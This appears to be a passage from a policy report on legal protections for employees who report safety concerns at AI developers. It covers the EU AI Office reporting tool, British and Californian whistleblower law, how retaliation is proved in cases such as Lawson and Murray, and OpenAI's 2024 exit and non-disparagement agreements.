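The European Union also required the Commission to assess the Directive by 17 December 2025 and to consider extending it to further areas, in particular workers' health and safety. That extension would help some people who report unsafe workplaces, but it wouldn't by itself protect reports of dangers that break no law.

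### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

People can report breaches of the AI Act to national authorities, but the AI Office is the obvious recipient for reports about frontier models. It launched an online whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025, after the chairs of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommended a dedicated channel.

People can use the tool if they have a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models or to an AI system that the Office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among these people. Since the Omnibus, the Office mainly supervises systems built by the same company or group as the underlying model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The evaluator clearly qualifies, but the analyst probably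 doesn't, because national authorities supervise most hiring software.

Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* distinguishes the whistleblower tool, which lets whistleblowers stay anonymous, from the complaints form. Anybody can use the form, including a customer or a campaign group, but they must give their name.

A whistleblower writes the report in any official EU language and attaches documents. The European Commission then uses a secure inbox to send updates and ask questions, so officials can follow up without learning who the person is. This is a real advantage over an anonymous letter, because the evaluator's first message will rarely contain everything an investigator needs. Pingen gives three deadlines:

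- Within seven working days, the Office confirms that it has received the report.
- Within 14 working days, it tells the person whether it has the authority to handle the case.
- Within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances, it gives feedback on what it has done.

AIWI adds that only three members of staff receive the reports, and that the Office needs the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI had advised on the channel's policies, so it isn't neutral, but it concedes that it cannot verify how these safeguards work in practice. Even with good confidentiality, the company may guess who sent the log of the unfinished test if only four employees could open it. The Directive protects people who report anonymously and are later identified, if they meet its other conditions.

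The tool accepts some reports that the law does not protect. Article 87 covers only infringements of the Act, but at the tool's launch the Office also invited information about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Reports of lawful but dangerous conduct may be useful to the Office, and an employee could mistake this invitation for an assurance that they are safe to make.

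The Office may not be the best recipient legally. In 2025 Koivula and Koch expected people to get the strongest protection by reporting to a national authority, which could pass the case on. But the Directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as those who report to national ones, so the difference should be small, at least where national law follows the Directive properly.

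### What the Office can do with a report

For the first eight months, the AI Office could receive reports but could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Wilson Sonsini puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

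The Omnibus gave the Office further powers over the AI systems it supervises, such as a chatbot built on the provider's own model. The Office can order a company to preserve data and documents, inspect premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. An order to preserve data could be especially useful to the evaluator, whose case depends on a log that the company might otherwise delete.

The Office has begun to use its powers, though cautiously. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November it had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. But Wilson Sonsini reports that the Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", less formal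 conversations with the company. The Office is also small, with 36 people in its evaluation unit, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

A small office probably gains more from whistleblowers than a large one. Thirty-six people cannot check every test at every developer, but they could ask for a particular log if somebody told them it existed. But the shortage of staff could also leave a complicated report waiting for months.

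Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the tool works. Member states must send the Commission yearly figures on the reports their authorities receive and the investigations that follow, if those figures are available centrally. The Directive does not require the AI Office to do the same.

### Reporting to Brussels from California

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. An evaluator in San Francisco may therefore know about a breach of European law. AIWI confirms that people outside the EU can use the tool.

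Employees in California would gain little protection from the EU Whistleblower Directive by writing to Brussels. Koivula and Koch explain that the Directive applies only if EU law governs the working relationship. An American office worker on an EU employment contract would be covered, but most employees in California have American contracts. If the company fired one of them for writing to Brussels, the Directive would not help them get the job back.

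American law may not help much either. SB 53 does not list any foreign regulator among the permitted recipients of reports, and it is unclear whether a court would treat the AI Office as a government agency under California's general whistleblower law. AIWI suggests some people might qualify for protection through the US Securities and Exchange Commission if their information shows the company misled its shareholders. That requires a separate procedure, and AIWI advises seeing a lawyer first.

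AIWI cites the Office's confidentiality, technical expertise and enforcement powers as reasons to report anyway. The last two are probably the strongest, since no American authority has comparable powers over frontier models. An evaluator with evidence of a false safety statement could also send it to California's attorney general, whom SB 53 does name as a recipient of reports. The law would protect that report, although the company might later claim that it had acted against the evaluator only because of the report to Brussels.

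### Danger without a breach of law in Britain

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added protections for whistleblowers to the Employment Rights Act 1996. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show at least one of several kinds of wrongdoing or harm, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation and danger to the health or safety of any individual.

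Under the British act, the danger doesn't have to involve a breach of law or a minimum number of victims, which makes the act closer to New York's Labor Law 740 than to SB 53 or the Directive. It could protect an employee who reports a dangerous model used only inside the company, whereas the AI Act may not. The British act also protects the analyst, because age discrimination breaches a legal obligation.

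The evaluator's unfinished test is again a difficult case. The information must tend to show that somebody's health or safety has been, is being or "is likely to be" endangered. In *Kraus v Penna*, a case about the related ground of legal obligations, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. The worker has to show that danger is probable, not that injury is, but a log that stops partway may not be enough to show this.

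The act covers fewer people than the Directive. It protects employees, agency workers and some contractors, but generally not the genuinely self-employed, volunteers, or job applicants outside the health service.

Reporting to the employer is the easiest route. To report to a regulator, the worker must choose one from an official list of "prescribed persons". They must also reasonably believe that the matter falls within its remit and that the information is substantially true. Several of the listed regulators could receive a concern about AI:

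- The Information Commissioner covers data protection, so the analyst could report how the screening model uses applicants' personal data.
- The Financial Conduct Authority covers financial firms, including those that use AI for lending.
- The Health and Safety Executive covers risks at work and some risks to the public that arise from work.
- Ofcom covers the communications services that it regulates.

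Workers can also go to a member of Parliament about any matter on the list. None of these is an obvious recipient for a report that a frontier model can help with a biological weapon. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, would understand the evaluator's log far better, but it is a research body without regulatory powers and was not on the list in 2025. A worker who goes to a body outside the list must generally meet the conditions for wider disclosures, which also apply to the press. The disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances and not made for personal gain. Usually the worker must also have already raised the matter, or have good reason to fear retaliation or that evidence will be concealed.

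Recent reforms have not addressed this. The Employment Rights Act 2025 made sexual harassment an explicit ground for protection from April 2026, but added nothing specific to AI. Some peers argued for an independent Office of the Whistleblower while the bill was before Parliament, but the final act does not create one. Adding the AI Security Institute to the list would help the evaluator more directly, and ministers can do this by order, without a new act of Parliament.

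## How a retaliation claim is proved and what it can win

Suppose the evaluator works in California and tells the attorney general that the company never finished the test. Two months later the company dismisses the evaluator and blames a reorganisation. To win, the evaluator must show a protected report, an adverse act and a link between them. Nobody will dispute the dismissal, and the report probably qualifies under SB 53, so most of the argument will be about the link. The company knows why it dismissed the evaluator, who has to infer the reason from timing, appraisals and whatever emails the company hands over.

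### Proving the link

SB 53 splits the burden of proof between the employee and the company. Under section 1107.1(g), as FindLaw publishes it, the employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that retaliation was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the evaluator anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. AALRR's *California Supreme Court Confirms Worker Friendly Evidentiary Standard for Whistleblower Retaliation Claims* defines clear and convincing evidence as a showing that a fact is highly probable.

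California's general whistleblower law has used the same two steps since 2003, and Wallen Lawson's case shows how much they can matter. Lawson looked after paint displays in hardware stores for the manufacturer PPG. He alleged that his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong shade, so that the store would have to discount it and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson made two anonymous complaints to the company's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG eventually stopped the practice but kept the supervisor in charge of evaluating Lawson. Some months later it fired him for poor performance, and he had often missed his sales targets.

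A federal trial court applied an older test, which required Lawson to prove that the performance explanation was a pretext. He couldn't, so he lost without a trial. The California Supreme Court held that this was the wrong test. As Kruger (2022) explains in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, the older test is meant to find the one true reason behind a decision, but employers often have several. Under the two-step rule, a worker can meet the first burden even if legitimate reasons also contributed. This should help the evaluator a lot, since an employer could find something to criticise in most people's work records.

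Trevor Murray's case against the bank UBS depended on what "contributing factor" means. Murray, a research strategist, told a supervisor in December 2011 and January 2012 that traders were pressing him to skew his reports. UBS dismissed him about a month after the second complaint, in what it called a cost-cutting campaign. A jury awarded him $903,300 under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A federal appeals court threw out the award in 2022 because the trial judge had not told jurors to look for retaliatory intent. In 2024 the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), a worker has to prove that the complaint contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer felt any hostility.

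In February 2025, a year after Murray's victory, the appeals court threw out his award again because the trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025) requires the report to have actually helped cause the dismissal. It gives the example of a company that consults its lawyers before dismissing a whistleblower. The report affects how the dismissal happens but need not be a reason for it. The Supreme Court declined to hear Murray's second appeal in November 2025, as Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award* (2025) reports, leaving him without an award almost 14 years after he lost his job.

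According to Murray's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), eight other federal appeals courts use the broader definition. A worker with a Sarbanes-Oxley claim may therefore do better in San Francisco than in Manhattan. The disagreement would also carry over to the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which takes its burdens of proof from the same statute.

The evaluator will also need evidence that somebody who influenced the dismissal knew about the report. Reporting anonymously makes retaliation less likely, but if the company guesses who sent the log and later denies having known, the link between the report and the dismissal becomes much harder to prove.

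### When the employer would have done it anyway

Even if a worker proves that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment, the employer can win by showing that it would have acted the same way anyway. Donald Ververka ran a home for veterans in California and reported problems such as broken lifts and missing heating. The state agency he worked for recommended his removal a few days after he repeated his concerns. A jury found that his reports contributed to the recommendation, but that the agency would have made it anyway because of how he managed the home. The California Court of Appeal held in *Ververka v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2024) that this defence bars all relief, including a formal declaration that the agency had acted wrongly, which a worker in a similar discrimination case could have obtained.

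Another California court reached the same result on legal fees in 2025. Borkenheim (2025), in *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law*, therefore advises employers to document their reasons for any action that an employee might see as retaliation. SB 53 uses almost the same words as the general law, so courts will probably read it the same way. The evaluator's company would have a good defence if it had put the whole testing team on a redundancy list before the report, but a much weaker one if it drew up the list a week afterwards.

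The EU Whistleblower Directive requires less proof from the worker at the outset. Under Article 21, reproduced in *Protection Measures* (2020), the worker must establish only that they made a report and suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, so an evaluator in Paris would not have to prove that the report caused it. The employer must prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds".

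What the employer has to prove is less clear. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Burden of proof for whistleblower claims must be fully reversed* calls "duly justified grounds" loose wording that could let employers excuse reprisals. It cites the Directive's preamble, which says the employer should show that its action was "not linked in any way" to the report. If national courts follow the preamble, European employers will find claims harder to defend than Californian employers, who can admit that the report had some influence on their action and still win. But the European Commission's 2024 review found that some member states had not properly adopted the reversed burden, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Conformity Check*.

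### What a successful claim can win

Under SB 53, an employee can sue for damages for any harm suffered, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* explains, and the court may add reasonable legal fees. These fees can exceed the damages. According to the law firm Miller Nash, Murray's award included $653,300 in back pay (lost wages) and $250,000 for non-economic harm. His legal fees and costs came to another $1.77 million, almost twice that total.

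The federal bill is more generous. Its Senate text would entitle a successful worker to reinstatement with full seniority, double back pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal fees. Reinstatement may be less useful in practice, because after four years the evaluator's team may no longer exist, and few people would want to return to a manager they had just beaten in court.

California's best remedy is probably the early injunction, a court order that could make the company reinstate the evaluator while the case is still going on. To grant one, a judge needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other covered employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. It would not stop the company from dismissing the evaluator for unrelated misconduct, and it is not yet clear how willing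 judges will be to make a frontier developer take someone back onto its safety team.

The Institute for Law & AI puts the public penalty at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with a cap of $1 million for breaking other parts of SB 53. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer, takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes.

### Deadlines and private arbitration

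Some workers lose because they miss the filing deadline, before anyone considers the merits of their claim. Sarbanes-Oxley originally gave workers 90 days to complain to the labour department, and Congress later extended this to 180. The limit for retaliation over ordinary workplace safety is 30 days, according to Mondaq's *OSHA Self Audit Programs That Can Lead to Whistleblower Claims*, and someone who has just lost their job could easily spend that long looking for a lawyer.

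SB 53 sets no deadline of its own, so California's general limits apply, usually three years for a lawsuit. The federal bill's limits for a lawsuit are six years from the violation and three years from when the worker learns the key facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. But the worker must first complain to the labour department, under procedures borrowed from an aviation safety law that allows only 90 days. Unless Congress changes this, the 90-day deadline is the one workers will miss.

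Many employment contracts also require workers to take disputes to arbitration, a private hearing before a paid arbitrator instead of a judge and jury. The hearing is usually confidential, so colleagues may never find out that the company retaliated, and the loser has little chance of an appeal. Arbitration can be faster and cheaper than court, though, so it isn't always worse for the worker. The federal bill would make these clauses unenforceable for AI whistleblowers, as Sarbanes-Oxley already does for people who report securities fraud. SB 53 has no such provision, and a state ban might not have survived because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides many state rules against arbitration. This is one of the stronger reasons for a federal law, even in California.

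### How often workers win

No useful figures exist yet for AI cases. The best substitute is the record of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US labour department agency that investigates complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley and many other whistleblower laws.

In the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley, OSHA resolved 361 complaints and found for the employee in 13 of them, or 3.6%. Employees who appealed to the Labor Department's administrative law judges won 6 of 93 cases. Moberly (2007) collected these decisions in *Unfulfilled Expectations* and found that most employees lost on legal grounds, for example because they worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company or had reported a kind of fraud the Act didn't cover. A third of those who lost before a judge had missed the 90-day deadline for filing a complaint.

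Moberly also thought that OSHA was misapplying the burden of proof. When OSHA reached the question of whether the report had contributed to the retaliation, employees won 10.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before the judges. The 55.6% figure is based on very few cases, but other evidence also points to poor investigations. In 2010 the department's inspector general judged 80% of OSHA's investigations inadequate, according to PEER's *Inspector General Rips OSHA Whistleblower Program*.

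Formal wins have not become more common. OSHA's figures for fiscal 2023, still the latest on its statistics page in May 2026, are below.

| Outcome, fiscal 2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley | All laws OSHA enforces |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the worker | 2 | 23 |
| Settled | 17 | 868 |
| Dismissed | 73 | 2,154 |
| Worker moved the case to federal court | 12 | 42 |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 562 |
| Total | 114 | 3,649 |

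These numbers look less bleak if settlements count as successes. In about 17% of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and 24% of all complaints, the worker got something. But a settlement could be a full year's pay or just a neutral reference, and the table doesn't list amounts.

The 17% figure is an unreliable estimate of the evaluator's chance of winning. Some of the dismissed complaints were no doubt weak, and employers may settle very strong claims before anyone files them. Modesitt (2013), in *Why Whistleblowers Lose*, considers it nearly impossible to generalise from Sarbanes-Oxley cases to other whistleblower cases. California also lets the evaluator skip OSHA and go straight to court. Still, the figures are a good reason not to assume that a worker with a true story will probably win.

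### What reporting is worth to the evaluator

An invented example shows how these rules combine. It counts only money, and it leaves out the reward programmes that pay some whistleblowers a share of the fines they bring about. The assumptions are:

- The evaluator earns $300,000 a year and has $1 million in unvested shares, which the company cancels on dismissal.
- Reporting brings a 40% chance of dismissal, followed by a year out of work. Modesitt cites studies in which 22% and 82% of employees who reported wrongdoing suffered some form of retaliation, so 40% is a guess between them.
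- A lawsuit costs $200,000 and has a 25% chance of success. Success means recovering the lost salary, the value of the shares and the legal costs, four years later.
- Money loses 5% of its value for each year of delay, and the court adds no interest.

Dismissal followed by a lawsuit costs the evaluator $1.5 million. A 25% chance of recovering all of it is worth $375,000, or about $309,000 after allowing for the delay. The evaluator's expected loss is therefore $1.19 million if dismissed, and about $477,000 from reporting, since the chance of dismissal is 40%. An evaluator who stays silent loses nothing, because any harm from the model falls on other people.

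The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Expected loss from reporting |
|---|---|
| None | $477,000 |
| Judgment after one year instead of four | $457,000 |
| Double back pay, as in the federal bill | $452,000 |
| Chance of winning rises from 25% to 50% | $353,000 |
| Injunction returns the evaluator to work after two months in half of dismissals | $288,000 |
| Chance of dismissal falls from 40% to 20% | $238,000 |

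Double back pay helps the evaluator little, because most of the loss is in shares rather than salary. Whether the court counts the shares matters much more. If it excluded them, the lawsuit would not be worth its cost, even with double back pay. Better odds in court help more, but even a certain victory would leave an expected loss of about $106,000 because of the four-year wait.

Of the changes to the lawsuit in the table, an early injunction helps most, because the evaluator keeps the shares. The estimate may overstate the benefit, since people who fail to get an injunction tend to have weaker cases. But even if none of them won at trial, the expected loss would be $350,000, about the same as if the chance of winning doubled. California already offers this remedy, so its value will depend on how often and how quickly judges grant it.

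The biggest improvement comes from making dismissal less likely, and the small penalty is a weakness because it adds little to the company's expected costs. On these numbers, dismissing the evaluator exposes the company to about $375,000 in expected damages and legal fees, plus its own lawyers' bills. The $10,000 penalty adds only $2,500. A $1 million penalty would add $250,000, though a large developer might still pay it to avoid delaying a launch. Nobody knows what size of penalty would halve the risk of dismissal.

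The analyst at the ordinary firm, with a salary of $100,000 and no shares, has less to lose than the evaluator, but the same lawsuit would cost $200,000 for an expected recovery of about $62,000. The analyst's report has firmer legal protection than the evaluator's, but to use it the analyst would probably need a lawyer willing to be paid only after a win.

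## How contracts and equity keep employees silent

Many employees agree to limit what they tell outsiders long before they notice a problem. They usually sign one agreement when they take the job and may sign another when they leave. These contracts can deter people who would otherwise have a good retaliation claim. The contracts also bind former employees, whom the company can no longer dismiss.

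### What the agreements forbid

Companies use four restrictions, often several in one document:

- A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), forbids a person to share certain information. It could stop the evaluator from giving a journalist the log of the unfinished test.
- A non-disparagement clause forbids a person to criticise the company, often for life. It could stop the evaluator from saying that the company rushes its testing, even if the evaluator revealed no confidential facts.
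- A secrecy term forbids a person to reveal that the agreement exists, so nobody can tell whether a former employee is content or has promised to stay quiet.
- Equity terms let the company cancel a person's shares or stop them from selling.

Confidentiality agreements are the most common contracts that keep employees silent. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) cites an estimate that they bind 57% of US employees. It also cites a review of contracts from trade-secret lawsuits, in which 97% covered more than trade secrets and almost all lasted indefinitely. Contracts that end up in court may be stricter than most, but a ban on sharing anything the employer calls confidential seems to be normal.

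Equity matters more at AI companies than at most employers because it often makes up most of a person's pay. Employees earn their shares over several years and expect to keep those that have "vested", even if they leave. But staff at a private company can't sell their shares on a stock exchange, so they usually have to wait for the company to arrange a sale, known as a tender offer. A company that controls who can take part can put pressure on former employees without cancelling their shares.

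### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used all four restrictions. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that the company's exit agreement banned former employees from criticising it for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach, according to the passage the blogger Willison quotes. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement or broke its terms could lose all their vested equity.

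Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues put the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He had already earned this equity, whereas the invented evaluator in the earlier example stood to lose unvested shares.

A few days later Vox published some of the documents. In one letter, OpenAI told departing staff to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days, and the company resisted requests for more time to consult a lawyer. Most people signed. When one former employee hired a lawyer and still refused, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him instead that he would be ineligible for future tender offers, which meant he might never be able to sell his shares.

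The incorporation documents of the company that held the equity went further and gave OpenAI "sole and absolute discretion" to reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero. An employee could therefore have lost vested shares without resigning or criticising the company publicly.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after the first story. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then found Altman's signature on the incorporation documents, from April 2023, and Kwon's on the letter with the 60-day deadline. Altman may not have read every clause of the long legal document he signed, but the letter Kwon signed stated the condition in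 one plain sentence.

What Altman knew remained in dispute. Fortune (2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused him in a court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about it. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration was part of a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. According to CNBC (2024), it also promised to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms and to remove them from its standard exit documents. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which each side had promised not to criticise the other. This may be why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says the company was releasing "a majority" of former employees. OpenAI was vaguer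 about tender offers, telling Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change.

If OpenAI's account is right, Kokotajlo kept his shares and nobody else lost theirs. But the threat of losing equity had already led people to sign non-disparagement agreements, and outsiders struggled to identify them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* tried to list them, and removed several people who said they had never signed. Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, said she had been released from her agreement only recently. METR independently evaluates frontier models, including OpenAI's, so she had been contractually barred from criticising a company whose models it was her job to judge.

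### The complaint to the SEC

The exit agreements mostly raised the question of whether staff could criticise OpenAI publicly. In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers alleged that the company's agreements also discouraged staff from talking to regulators. The Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that they had filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* says the agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with a regulator.

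Contracts that discourage employees from reporting to the SEC may be illegal. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, for instance by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not have to show that the threat worked. In 2015, in its first case under the rule, it fined the engineering contractor KBR $130,000 over a form used in internal investigations. The form warned witnesses that they could be disciplined for discussing the matter without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of no one whom the form had silenced.

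OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and denied ever trying to bar reports to regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman for evidence, asking how many employees had asked since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them (Grassley, 2024). The number would help to show whether staff thought the agreements required them to get permission, though it would leave out anyone too nervous to ask. Altman said that the company wanted current and former employees to feel comfortable raising concerns, and pointed to the terms it had voided in May, according to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

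### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of frontier developers published their open letter on 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* calls on AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. They will not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
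2. They will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They will let current and former employees raise these concerns with the public too, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. They will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risk after other processes have failed.

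The fourth principle is the most demanding for companies, because it would excuse some breaches of confidentiality. The signatories limit it by accepting that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should start with the anonymous process, once an adequate one exists. They don't explain who decides whether a process has failed, and an employee who has lost a fair argument about risk could sincerely believe that it has.

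In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, a commentary on the letter, signatory William Saunders distinguishes between concerns about risk, trade secrets and other confidential information. A concern about risk is an argument that a system is causing harm or could do so. Trade secrets would help another organisation copy the system. Confidential information also includes internal discussions and details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. The evaluator's log mainly shows that a test stopped early, so it could be confidential without being a trade secret. Under the fourth principle, the evaluator could publish it if reporting it elsewhere had achieved nothing.

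The letter made few specific accusations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one in Kokotajlo's accompanying press interview, the claim that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggests that the signatories' agreements may have prevented them from saying more. Or they may have had little more to say, and outsiders could not tell which explanation was right. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

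### Which promises the law overrides

A company cannot enforce every promise of silence. The table shows the main American limits, starting with those that protect reports to officials.

| Legal limit | Whom a person may tell | About what |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | The SEC | Possible breaches of securities law |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act, 2016 | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence | A suspected violation of law |
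| California SB 53, 2026 | The recipients named in the act | Violations and dangers that covered employees may report |
| California SB 1300, 2019 | Anyone | Unlawful acts in the workplace |
| Illinois SB 75, 2020 | Anyone | Unlawful employment practices |
| New Jersey S 121, 2019 | Anyone | Discrimination, retaliation or harassment |

The trade-secrets act gives a person immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The evaluator could therefore send California's attorney general a log containing details of how the model works. The immunity would not cover sending the same log to a newspaper, or reporting a danger that broke no law to an official.

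The state laws allow people to speak publicly, but only about illegal conduct, and their drafters were thinking mainly of harassment and discrimination. These laws would probably protect the analyst who wanted to tell a reporter about age discrimination in hiring. The evaluator could argue that a false statement about a safety test is an unlawful act in the workplace because it violates SB 53, but a court might decide that the legislature meant only offences against workers. Nothing in the table protects someone who wants to warn the public that a lawful model is dangerous.

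European law is somewhat better on this point. The EU Whistleblower Directive and the British whistleblowing act both override contract terms that would prevent protected disclosures, including disclosures to the press that meet their strict conditions. In America, Senator Grassley's office cites restrictive NDAs as a reason for his AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but the bill would not protect disclosures to the press either.

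### Evidence that NDAs suppress information

A clause can deter people even if no court would enforce it, because they may not know the law or want to pay a lawyer to explain it. The best evidence of how much NDAs suppress comes from laws on NDAs in California, Illinois and New Jersey. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) studied how these laws affected anonymous reviews of employers on Glassdoor.

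The researchers compared industries as well as states, because the laws came with other measures against harassment that might have improved workplaces. In a survey of 33,000 workers, 70% of those in professional, scientific and technical services had NDAs, compared with 41% in construction. If NDAs had been suppressing criticism, reviews should have become harsher mainly in industries that used them heavily, and only in states that had changed the law.

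In about 3.7 million reviews posted between 2015 and mid-2021, the laws lowered ratings by about 0.16 stars out of five, or 5%, in an industry with average NDA use. One-star reviews became 16% more common and five-star reviews about 14% less common. People wrote 8% more about the disadvantages of their jobs but no more about the advantages. They also became about 20% less likely to hide details such as their job title, which suggests they were less afraid of retaliation.

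The final version of the study, the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), reports slightly larger effects, with ratings falling about 6% and mentions of harassment rising 24%. The 2022 draft attributed 20–30% of the effects on ratings and concealment to news coverage of NDAs rather than to the legal change itself.

Holstead and colleagues studied business press coverage after the same three laws, which is closer than Glassdoor reviews to a warning about a frontier model. Between 2018 and 2021, companies based in the states that passed them received more coverage than companies elsewhere, and the extra articles were more negative and more often cited employees as sources. Coverage of financial news, which the laws should not have affected, didn't change. Journalists may also have looked harder for such stories at the time, so the laws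 might not explain the whole increase.

The increase came mainly from companies with many employees, where it is harder to identify who spoke to a journalist. Weaker NDAs may therefore help the evaluator less, since few people could open the log.

Other research suggests that some of the suppressed information was useful. *Building Human Capital* cites a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that whistleblowers prompted substantially more workplace safety inspections after states restricted NDAs. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an early draft, finds that workplace safety also improved. These studies cover ordinary workplace hazards, and nobody has measured how NDA restrictions affect warnings about AI.

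### The case for secrecy

AI companies have secrets worth protecting. A competitor or a hostile government could use a stolen training method immediately, and OpenAI (2026) cites national security as its reason for still forbidding current and former employees to reveal trade secrets. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections because they might expose such secrets, although Anthropic supported SB 53. Executives also worry that staff could leak whatever they liked and call it whistleblowing.

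Secrecy may also help safety work. An engineer who expects colleagues to publish internal messages might stop writing down doubts about a model, which would leave fewer records for evaluators to find.

*Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026) answers the first argument by pointing out that other laws already protect most of the valuable information, so courts could enforce confidentiality agreements more narrowly without exposing it. If a former employee spreads damaging falsehoods, the company can sue for defamation, as the Financial Times' *The NDA boom is bad for both employers and workers* (2021) notes. These answers seem right for ordinary trade secrets, but they work less well for a log that shows how to carry out an attack, because a lawsuit afterwards would not make the information secret again. It would be better to send such a log to an official who can understand it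 and keep it confidential, though there are few such officials.

The argument about candour is harder to test. Sockin and colleagues' final results give a little evidence against it, since reviewers gave management 6% more advice after the laws changed. But people writing anonymous reviews may behave differently from engineers in a meeting.

These arguments do little to justify a lifelong non-disparagement clause, because a former employee can say that a company takes too many risks without revealing a training method, an attack or what a colleague said in private.

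### What the agreements contain now

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff report to outside authorities, including Congress and California's attorney general, without telling the company first, but it lists unauthorised disclosure, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. The evaluator could therefore send the log to the attorney general but might face discipline for giving it to a reporter. An appendix for EU staff states that the law may protect public disclosures in limited circumstances. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it still had non-disparagement clauses only where both sides had agreed to them.

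Anthropic has also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative. The company said it would not enforce older terms against employees who raise safety concerns. This is narrower than releasing people from those terms, because a former employee with a different complaint might still have to stay quiet.

After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published the critical memoir *Careless People* in 2025, Meta used an arbitration clause to stop her from promoting it. Transformer describes her on stage in London later that year, gesturing to the other speaker to answer whenever the conversation approached Facebook. The dispute was over a memoir, but employees who want to warn about an AI model could reasonably take it into account.

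OpenAI's promise on equity covers only vested shares. Most of its staff work "at will", meaning the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and Transformer points out that dismissed employees could lose lucrative future payouts.

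## How an internal channel handles an AI concern

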